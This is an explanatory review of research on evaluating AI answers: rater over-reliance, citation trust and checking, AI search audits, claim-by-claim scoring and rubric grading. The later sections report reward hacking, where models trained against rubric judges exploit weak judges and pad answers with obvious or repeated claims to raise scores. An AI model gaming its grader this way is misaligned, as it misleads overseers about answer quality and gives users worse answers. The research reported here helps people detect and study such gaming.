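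The researchers recruited ten separate groups of about 72 raters each to see whether the assistant could still help with those 280 sentences. One group worked without assistance. The others saw different parts of the assistant's output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups, both for all 280 sentences and split by whether the assistant's verdict was right.

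| What raters saw | All sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is not in the paper but follows from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the assistant was right and worse than chance when it was wrong, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. Raters who saw only search results and quotes improved less when the assistant was right but did not get worse when it was wrong, perhaps because a wrong verdict can still come with useful quotes.

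In the remaining groups, showing an overall verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while the drop with a verdict alone was not statistically significant. Search results without selected quotes made little difference (68.7%), so selecting quotes seems to matter.

The six-point gain from quotes is uncertain. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. When they repeated the test with a bonus for accuracy, raters with quotes scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study reports overall accuracy but not how often raters accepted false sentences, so it doesn't establish whether quotes reduced the false positive rate. The harm from verdicts is better supported,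 since raters over-relied on the full output again in the bonus experiment.

Practice helped raters about as much as quotes did. In a later round, when many raters had done similar tasks before, unassisted raters were 74.1% accurate on the 280 sentences. Quotes no longer significantly improved accuracy, and raters who saw the full output with confidence scores did worse, at 70.0%.

Combining people and the assistant worked better than either alone. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 89.3% when the assistant's verdicts were used where it was confident and the majority vote of unassisted raters was used for the other 280. It rose to 91.3% when the raters had quotes, but some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy would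 probably be slightly lower on new sentences.

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023), found a similar problem with explanations. People checked claims using either search results or a language model's explanation. Those with explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this problem, but neither this nor combining explanations with search results made them significantly more accurate than people with search results alone. Explanations save raters time because the model has already interpreted the evidence, but raters who accept its interpretation also take on its mistakes.

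### Verified quotes in debates

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debate with judges who could not read the text the questions were about. The advisers could read it, and software confirmed which of their quotes were really in the text, so the judges had some information that neither adviser could have made up.

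Debate can also expose a selective quote. Suppose the question is whether a character intends to leave home. One adviser quotes her promise to stay, and the other quotes the next line, in which she buys a train ticket. Both quotes are exact, but a judge who heard only from the first adviser wouldn't have seen the second quote. Menick and colleagues suggested debate for this reason and for claims that no single quote can support. For example, a judge could accept that no US president was an AI researcher if an opponent with a strong incentive to find one failed.

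Both studies compared debate with a single adviser who could also quote the text, so their results show the value of having an opponent, not how much the quotes contributed. To measure that, researchers would need to show judges the same arguments with and without quotes. Jain and colleagues summarize this research as showing that debate helps when the advisers know something the judge doesn't, and brings little benefit otherwise.

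Their own study included a debate group, whose raters saw two complete outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Both contained quotes. These raters were 64.9% accurate, significantly below the 73.3% accuracy of raters who saw search results and quotes without arguments. Quotes therefore seemed to help without a debate, while a debate that included quotes did not help. However, this was a weak version of debate. The assistant had not been trained to argue both sides, the two sides could not reply to each other, and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition.

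### When nobody opens the source

Raters in these experiments could read the quotes, but most chatbot users see only a citation number or a link after a claim. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. They had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. The citations were the top search results for the answer for some participants, and random pages from earlier participants' questions for others.

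Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so they did notice some of the irrelevant pages. They could see a page's address by hovering over its citation number, but they checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and they may not have read the pages even then.

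Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have revealed problems, or people may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment measured trust rather than accuracy, so a higher rating was not necessarily a mistake. But citing a random page has no bearing on whether an answer is correct, so participants who trusted an answer more because of such a citation were responding to a surface cue.

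*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in votes on chatbots that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims.

Careful graders can also find references persuasive. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three researchers grade answers from four chatbots. One question asked about an AI summit in Brussels that never took place. Gemini described its results and cited credible sources on topics that such a summit might have discussed. A rater who recognized the sources, or even opened them to check that they were real, could still have accepted the answer. To find the error, the rater would have had to look for the summit itself. The study is too small to show how often this happens, but Oliveira and colleagues warn that dense text and many references "can create an illusion of validity".

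The benefit of evidence depends heavily on how often raters read it. Suppose raters accept 60% of wrong answers when they see a citation but don't open it, and 20% when they read the source. If they open one source in ten, they accept 56% of wrong answers. If they open eight in ten, they accept 28%. If they would accept only 50% without citations, then adding citations that they open one time in ten makes their grading worse.

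A developer can make graders more likely to read the evidence by putting the relevant passage next to the claim and asking whether it supports the claim, as Menick and colleagues did. Software that scores citations automatically could also help by showing graders which ones to check first.

### Time spent checking

Menick and colleagues expected quotes to make checking faster but did not report how long their raters took. Jain and colleagues found that every form of assistance made raters slower on the 280 difficult sentences, and that raters took longest when given search results alone. Quotes may save time compared with a thorough search, but raters without assistance probably don't search thoroughly for every sentence.

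The paper also gives the number of ratings per paid hour. The minutes in the table are 60 divided by that number, and probably include some time for the tutorial.

| Sentences and assistance | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918, no assistance | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| 611 with lower confidence, average of all ten groups | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| The same 611, with search results and quotes | 14.8 | 4.1 |
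| All 1,918, practised raters, average of four groups | 13.0 | 4.6 |

The 611 sentences were harder than average, so comparing the first and third rows doesn't show how much time the quotes added. The first and last rows cover the same sentences, and three of the four groups in the last row had assistance. The difference between these two rows suggests that assistance adds a lot of time, although practised raters may also have worked more carefully. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, where people rarely checked anything, the median participant spent 17 minutes on the whole task, or less than two minutes per question.

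Checking is easier when the source is a table. In Hennigen and colleagues' *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), a language model wrote text in which each figure was linked to a cell in the source data. Readers could see where a number came from without searching, so they checked the text faster. The link confirms that the model copied the number correctly, but the reader still has to notice errors in the surrounding sentence, such as describing a player's assists as points.

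Raters can also save time by checking fewer answers. In the first round, Jain and colleagues analysed an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. At that round's speed of 25.2 ratings per hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences would take about 419 paid hours. At the speed of raters with quotes, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of only the 280 difficult sentences would take about 104 hours. This saves rater time but uses more computation, because running the assistant 50 times on every sentence takes 95,900 runs, each with its own web searches.

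## Checking citations automatically

Software can fetch the cited pages that raters skip and use a model to check whether each page supports the claim. A developer can check thousands of citations this way without using any rater time. The check measures attribution, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim, so a claim can pass and still be false.

### Attribution and truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition that later tests have adopted. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]." The reader may do some reasoning. For example, if a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a claim about his age at the release is attributable to it.

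Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of their definition of attribution. If a web page claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, an answer that repeats the claim and cites the page is fully attributed. A true claim is not attributed if the linked page doesn't support it. Attribution also doesn't measure completeness, since an answer can cite good evidence for a drug's benefits and leave out its main risk.

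*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) checks separately whether the cited source supports each part of an answer and whether that source is credible. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds a third criterion, whether the source suits the user's situation. For example, a trial in healthy adults may support a claim about a dose but still be a poor guide for a child.

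### From an answer to a verdict

An automatic checker splits the answer into statements, matches each statement to its citations, fetches the sources, finds the relevant passages and decides whether they support the statement. It can make mistakes at every step.

Splitting can remove the context that gives a sentence its meaning. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the software replaces "he" with "George Harrison". The software also has to add when this was true, because Harrison was 25 for only a year. The complete claim is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

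Matching is difficult when it is unclear how much text a citation covers. A citation after two sentences may support both or only the second.

An automatic checker can't fetch a page that is behind a paywall or no longer exists. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search systems, couldn't read about 15% of the cited pages and left them out of the calculations that needed their text. If an answer has 100 citations, 15 pages are unreadable, and 60 of the other 85 support their claims, leaving out the unreadable pages gives a score of 71%. The true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. Invented addresses can disappear from the score in the same way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3 to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, and warned that scores calculated as if every address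 were real overestimate reliability.

Finding the passage is harder in a long page than in a short extract. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by having models cite 100-word passages, but commercial search systems usually cite whole pages.

The final decision can be wrong when a claim depends on several sources. Suppose three pages each give the running time of one film in the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy: 178, 179 and 201 minutes. Together they support the claim that the trilogy runs 558 minutes, but no single page does. Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a statement before checking it. Venkit and colleagues check each source separately, so a strict judge would find the total unsupported.

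### Citation recall and precision

ALCE, a test by Gao and colleagues, scores an answer's citations on two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this support.

Let φ(P, s) be 1 if passage P supports statement s and 0 if it doesn't. A statement counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and φ is 1 for all its cited passages joined together. A citation c counts towards precision if its statement counts towards recall and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if

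φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the statement's other citations, s) = 1

In other words, the citation doesn't support the statement by itself, and the other citations support the statement without it. The table applies these rules to an invented answer about a bridge. The answer has five statements and six citations, labeled A to F.

| Statement | What the sources contain | Counts towards recall | Citations that count towards precision |
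|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A gives the year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 500 metres long and cost £2 million. | B gives the length, C the cost | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It closed for repairs in 1978. | D reports the closure, E describes another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Traffic doubled after it reopened. | F reports a rise of 10% | No | 0 of 1 |
| It is now the region's busiest bridge. | No citation | No | None to count |

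Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. B counts because C can't support the whole statement without it. If C gave both the length and the cost, B would become irrelevant and precision would fall to 50%, although B would be as accurate as before. The answer in the table would score only 33% on Venkit and colleagues' measure, citation accuracy, because only A and D support a whole statement by themselves. Scores from different audits are therefore hard to compare.

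Better citations don't necessarily come with more correct answers. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT ambiguous factual questions, each with several correct short answers, and counted how many of those answers appeared in each reply.

| Method | Correct short answers included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from five retrieved passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Write four such answers, keep the one with the best citation recall | 40.2% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
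| Answer from memory, add citations afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Selecting answers by citation recall improved the citations but left correctness unchanged. Answers that a model wrote from memory were almost as correct as those based on retrieved passages, but had far worse citations. A model can also get a nearly perfect citation score by copying a passage and citing it, so the ALCE benchmark also measures fluency and correctness.

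### How accurate the checkers are

In ALCE, Gao and colleagues used an entailment model called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters, to check whether a passage supports a statement. Such models are trained on pairs of texts to judge whether the first implies the second. TRUE's judgments matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Precision is probably harder because deciding whether one citation is irrelevant can take several judgments.

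Most recent audits use an LLM judge instead, which can read a longer source and follow more detailed instructions. Several report good agreement with people, often measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal reports, the judge and an expert had a kappa of 0.82 across three questions: whether the cited law or case exists, is described faithfully, and applies. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas between 0.79 and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini on five classification tasks.

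Venkit and colleagues' judge did worse. On 100 decisions about whether a source supported a statement, its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.62. If half of the statements were supported and the judge erred equally often in both directions, it would have agreed with humans on about 81% of the decisions.

Some disagreements are about how strict to be. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. The study's two annotators agreed on only 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labeled, so a judge could hardly do much better. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that a majority vote among several judges doesn't establish the right threshold.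 It uses labels known to be correct to estimate the remaining error, much like correcting a judge's scores with a small expert-labeled sample.

A high accuracy figure can also come from an easy test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a checker that decides whether a cited work exists. It was right about 48 of 50 citations (96%), but 44 of the 50 were real, so a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%. On another set with more fabrications, the checker scored 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for that program, and caught 78% of the 73 fabrications. One person, the study's author, supplied all the human labels.

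Cheaper LLM judges may be good enough to check citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations and found no statistically distinguishable differences in how well they judged factual support. However, the labels came from six LLM judges, so the result shows agreement with other models, and errors that all the models make could go undetected.

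The number of model calls depends on which pairs of statements and sources the developer checks. In Venkit and colleagues' audit, GPT-5's deep-research answers averaged about 142 statements, 18 sources and 1.4 citations per statement. Checking only the citations would take about 200 verdicts per answer, while checking every statement against every source would take about 2,600. Checking every pair can also find support that the answer did not cite. The whole audit used around 80,000 verdicts. A person spending two minutes on each would need about 2,700 hours, which would cost about $67,000 at the $25 an hour that Venkit and colleagues paid their annotators.

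### Audits of AI search

The first large audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), used 34 human annotators instead of software. They assessed how Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat each answered 1,450 queries. Even obvious statements, such as "The Pope is Catholic", needed a source. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

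The replies that people found most useful tended to have the least accurate citations (the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copied closely from their sources. Copied sentences match the source but don't always answer the question. A developer who trained a system only on ratings of usefulness could therefore make its citations less accurate.

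SourceCheckup, an automatic checker for medical answers, found similar problems. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reports that the sources GPT-4 cited did not support about 30% of its statements, even when the model could look up documents. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

Venkit and colleagues asked nine systems 303 questions, 168 about contested issues and 135 from experts in various fields. Their results are from August 2025. The table covers the five deep-research systems, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The first column counts only statements relevant to the question.

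| System | Statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers on contested issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

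The gap between GPT-5's deep-research mode and the other systems is too large to be due to the judge alone, but the exact figures are doubtful. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. Three of GPT-5's other scores are exactly 87.5%, although they measure different things.

Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites one that found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. That test used different questions and a different method from Venkit and colleagues' audit, so its results don't show that Claude would score higher than GPT-5 in the audit.

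*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that deep-research agents can score well on working links and relevant pages while getting the facts wrong.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looked for the source of errors in three open deep-research systems, where several AI agents pass information to one another before one assembles the report. In the two systems built on stronger models, the main problem was that the coordinating agent attached the wrong citations. In the system built on smaller models, agents invented information at every stage. Fixes aimed at these errors raised citation recall by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points without making the reports worse.

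### Answers that mislead although their sources hold

A citation check can't detect evidence that an answer leaves out. In Venkit and colleagues' audit, GPT-5's deep-research mode had the best citations but presented only one side in more than half of its answers on contested issues.

An answer can also report a source accurately but apply it to the wrong question. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using Indian mutual funds. Over five years, one plan of the HDFC Flexi Cap fund returned 15.67% a year to someone who invested a single lump sum and 13.66% to someone who invested 5,000 rupees every month. If a monthly investor asks about their return and an assistant replies 15.67%, the number is in the data but wrong for that investor.

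In exploratory runs, Yadav and colleagues gave AI agents a tool that reported only the lump-sum return, which misled them in 35 of 72 answers about monthly investments. A check that every percentage in the answer appeared in the tool's output passed 31 of those 35 answers. This is unsurprising, because the agents had copied the number correctly.

A planned experiment tested LLM judges on 162 answers from three older models. Each model received a single figure with an ambiguous label. In one case, the question was about the net inflow into a category of funds, but the figure, labeled "growth", was the change in the category's total assets, which also reflects market movements. The models gave 96 wrong answers, 26 to precisely worded questions and 70 to vague ones.

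The table shows how many of these answers GPT-6.1 Sol accepted as correct, and how many of 61 acceptable answers it rejected. In some conditions, the judge was told what the user meant. The data dictionary explained what each figure measured.

| Told what the user meant | Also shown | Wrong answers accepted, vague questions (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted, precise questions (of 26) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
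|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| Yes | Data | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| Yes | Data and dictionary | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Data | 48 | 5 | 15 |
| No | Data and dictionary | 42 | 0 | 17 |

When the judge knew what the user meant, it accepted 28 wrong answers to vague questions if it saw the data, compared with 4 if it didn't. It may have taken a match between the answer's number and the data as confirmation. However, Yadav and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, and many of the answers were to the same few questions. Acceptance rose on six vague questions and fell on none (p = 0.03). Across all 96 wrong answers, it rose on seven questions and fell on three, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). A smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, accepted 21 wrong answers to vague questions with the data and 9 without it.

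The dictionary helped much more than the data alone. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the dictionary and told what the user meant, it accepted no wrong answers, though it rejected 23 of the 61 acceptable ones. But a judge in ordinary use doesn't have this information about the user's meaning. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol still accepted 42 of the 70 wrong answers to vague questions, most of which assumed a possible interpretation of the question without saying so.

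Yadav and colleagues stress that their study shows how these failures arise, not how often. It covers one country's mutual funds, many of the figures in this experiment were illustrative, and an AI model classified the answers. A person with financial training checked 50 of them and largely agreed with the model about which were wrong. The model also applied a strict standard, marking some answers wrong for not mentioning an alternative interpretation.

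To catch the remaining errors, Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the judge a correct answer for each possible interpretation, or a rubric that requires the answer to state which interpretation it uses, though they tested neither approach.

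## Grading claim by claim or against a rubric

Citation checkers split an answer into claims and compare each one with its cited source. A grader can judge correctness in the same way by checking each claim against a reliable source, even one the answer doesn't cite. This measures precision, the share of the answer's claims that are right. A rubric is a list of criteria that someone wrote before seeing the answer, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance", so grading against it can also detect omissions. For example, a biography of Mary I of England that contained only true claims but left out how she regained her place in the succession would get full marks for precision but could lose points on a rubric.

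Both methods should weaken the effect of presentation, because the grader answers many narrow questions instead of forming one impression. A false date looks less convincing on its own than in a fluent paragraph. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, add that a single overall score forces a judge to combine many qualities and obscures the reasons for the score. But the overall impression can still influence the grade when someone chooses which claims to check, when a criterion is vague, or when the separate verdicts are added up.

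### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split answers into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse, since 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into facts, and human annotators revised the list. Other annotators then used Wikipedia to label each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. An answer's score is

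supported facts / all facts

A system's score is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search system Perplexity 71.5%.

Two annotators labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity. Agreement would probably be lower on subjects more open to dispute than biographies. Each answer cost $4 to check, enough for 10 to 16 minutes of work at the annotators' rate of $15 to $25 an hour. The answers averaged only 111 to 155 words but contained 26 to 41 facts.

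To reduce this cost, Min and colleagues had a program find relevant Wikipedia passages for each fact and ask a language model whether the fact was true. Some versions also required a second model to assign the fact's wording a high enough probability. For each of the three systems, the best version came within 1.4 points of the human score. But the best version differed between systems, so a developer testing a new model wouldn't know which to choose.

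The small error is also an error in averages, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. Tossing a coin for each fact would give InstructGPT a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points off. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a small Llama model, but sometimes gave a less accurate average because most of its errors went in the same direction. The automatic score is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether one answer is correct.

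SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), uses web search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check a wider range of subjects. It splits answers into claims with FActScore's prompt and some extra preparation. For each claim, a model writes search queries, repeats the search if necessary, and judges the claim by the results. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) limited SAFE to three rounds of searching per claim. Even with that limit, a ChatGPT biography with the average 35 claims could take 105 rounds.

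Later work has mostly improved individual steps. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *DnDScore* (2024) adds context to claims that are unclear on their own. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tests whether the set of claims covers everything in the original without repeating anything. If the software reduces "California and New York banned plastic bags" to a claim about California, nobody will check the claim about New York.

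### Ten true claims and one error

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An answer makes ten true claims about ibuprofen and then says it is safe to take with warfarin, which is false because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Graded claim by claim, the answer scores 10/11, or 91%, even though it gets the patient's question wrong and would score 0% without the ten true claims.

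Suppose four of the ten true claims repeat others in different words and five are obvious, such as "ibuprofen is a medicine". The table shows how possible remedies would change the score.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every claim equally | 10 of 11 claims | 91% |
| Remove repeated claims | 6 of 7 claims | 86% |
| Remove repeated and obvious claims | 1 of 2 claims | 50% |
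| Give the decisive claim 10 points and the others 1 | 10 of 20 points | 50% |
| Fail any answer whose decisive claim is wrong | No sum | Fail |

Jiang and colleagues showed that Mistral-7B, a small language model, can be trained to pad biographies with obvious or repeated claims. Their remedy, CORE, selects a set of claims in which none implies another, and gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess. A claim's weight is −log p, where p is its probability given only obvious facts such as "this is a person". A claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. CORE also discards claims that follow from the obvious facts. The table shows average scores for Mistral's biographies.

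| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% on FActScore by writing obvious claims. With CORE, it scored less than 1%.

CORE uses its weights only to select claims, and every selected claim then counts equally. An answer with ten true, distinct and informative claims and the same error about warfarin would still score 91%. Weighting claims by importance would help, but someone has to know which claim determines whether the answer is correct.

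Deliberate padding may be rare in ordinary answers. When *DnDScore* removed duplicate claims from biographies written by models, most scores changed by less than two percent. The risk of padding is greater if a developer trains a model to raise the score.

### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 medical conversations using criteria that physicians wrote. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. An answer's score is its net points divided by the total available from positive criteria. If an answer earns 12 of 20 positive points and loses 4 for a dangerous suggestion, it scores 8/20, or 40%.

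*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1 judged each of the 41,180 criteria in a separate request, and the median answer had 12 criteria.

HealthBench compares graders with physicians using 60,896 physician verdicts on the consensus criteria. It measures agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a grader identifies criteria that are met and criteria that aren't. If 80% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.44.

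Graders who use a rubric can still disagree about whether an answer meets its criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that on 52 HealthBench cases, model graders agreed with physicians somewhat less than physicians agreed with one another (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728). In the Japanese version of the test, two physicians' agreement had a macro-F1 of 0.756, but their total scores for the same case differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100.

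### Keeping the criteria apart

In education, holistic scoring gives an essay a single mark, and analytic scoring gives separate marks for qualities such as organization and grammar. Analytic scoring is partly meant to reduce the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate mark, but the marks may still reflect that impression.

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) compared a human rater's marks for second-language writing with reference marks for each quality. The rater's overall marks correlated with the reference marks for logic at 0.762, while the rater's logic marks correlated with them at only 0.723. Two other qualities showed the same pattern. A halo effect could explain this, but good writers also tend to do well on several qualities.

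Language models have a similar problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges grade 2,377 essays from Brazil and the United States. Grading each quality in a separate call halved the halo effect compared with asking for all the marks at once. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges' halo effect was larger than that of trained human raters.

The Brazilian rubric has five qualities, so grading each one separately takes five calls per essay instead of one. Human graders would have to read each essay five times or assign each quality to a different rater. At 240 words a minute, the reading alone for a 500-word essay would take about ten minutes in total instead of two.

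The judges also differed in strictness despite sharing a rubric. On the Brazilian essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000, although all 12 judges' marks correlated about equally well with human marks. Calibrating a judge against human marks on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Repeating the same call made scores more stable but no more accurate.

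Grading each criterion in a separate call also helps when the criteria are simple yes-or-no questions. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which others it grades at the same time.

A rubric's presentation can also influence the verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels without changing their descriptions. This affected every judge to some degree. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the rubric changed which answer came first on 15% to 41% of prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) could predict judges' verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers. Some of this predictability is expected, since some criteria are easier to meet than others.

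Judges can also misapply a clear criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 53,447 cases where a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something only implied or missing from the answer. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or text on the same general topic. For example, a judge might accept "discuss your medicines with a doctor" as a warning not to combine warfarin and ibuprofen. Splitting compound criteria and requiring a quotation from the answer should make these mistakes easier to detect.

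### Rubrics, length and style

There is little direct evidence that rubrics make graders less sensitive to length and style than holistic grading does. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) measured the correlation between essay length and marks. When graders gave each essay a single mark, the correlation was 0.71 for people and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B. On a different set of essays, with separate marks for each quality, the model's correlation was 0.33, which was higher than people's on the same essays. The model's drop from 0.47 to 0.33 may be due to the different essays rather than the separate marks, and longer essays may have received higher marks because they were better.

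Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that judges showed no preference for longer answers when they graded 24 exam questions with official rubrics. But the rubrics included the official answers, and once the judges had those answers, the criteria added nothing measurable. Soumik included rubric prompts among nine strategies for reducing judges' biases.

The evidence for rubrics is stronger on agreement with experts. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own language model, describes DeCE, a method that turns a correct answer into criteria for that question. Some criteria test whether the graded answer's claims are right, and others test whether it leaves anything out. A judge that gave one overall score correlated with experts at only 0.35, and DeCE closed most of the gap. But DeCE's judge also had criteria derived from the correct answer, so the improvement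 can't be attributed to splitting the judgment alone.

More detailed rubrics can also make grading worse. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that they help on reasoning tasks but do harm on coding tasks if they contain irrelevant criteria.

### Higher scores without better answers

Developers also use rubrics to train models, especially on questions that have no single correct answer. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. The model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

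Mahmoud and colleagues tested for both problems by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. One version learned from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked which criteria the model had newly received credit for meeting. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

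Even the stronger judge did not ensure better answers. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. These ratings came from language models rather than an answer key.

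About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. On HealthBench, the corresponding shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every mistake it might make. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

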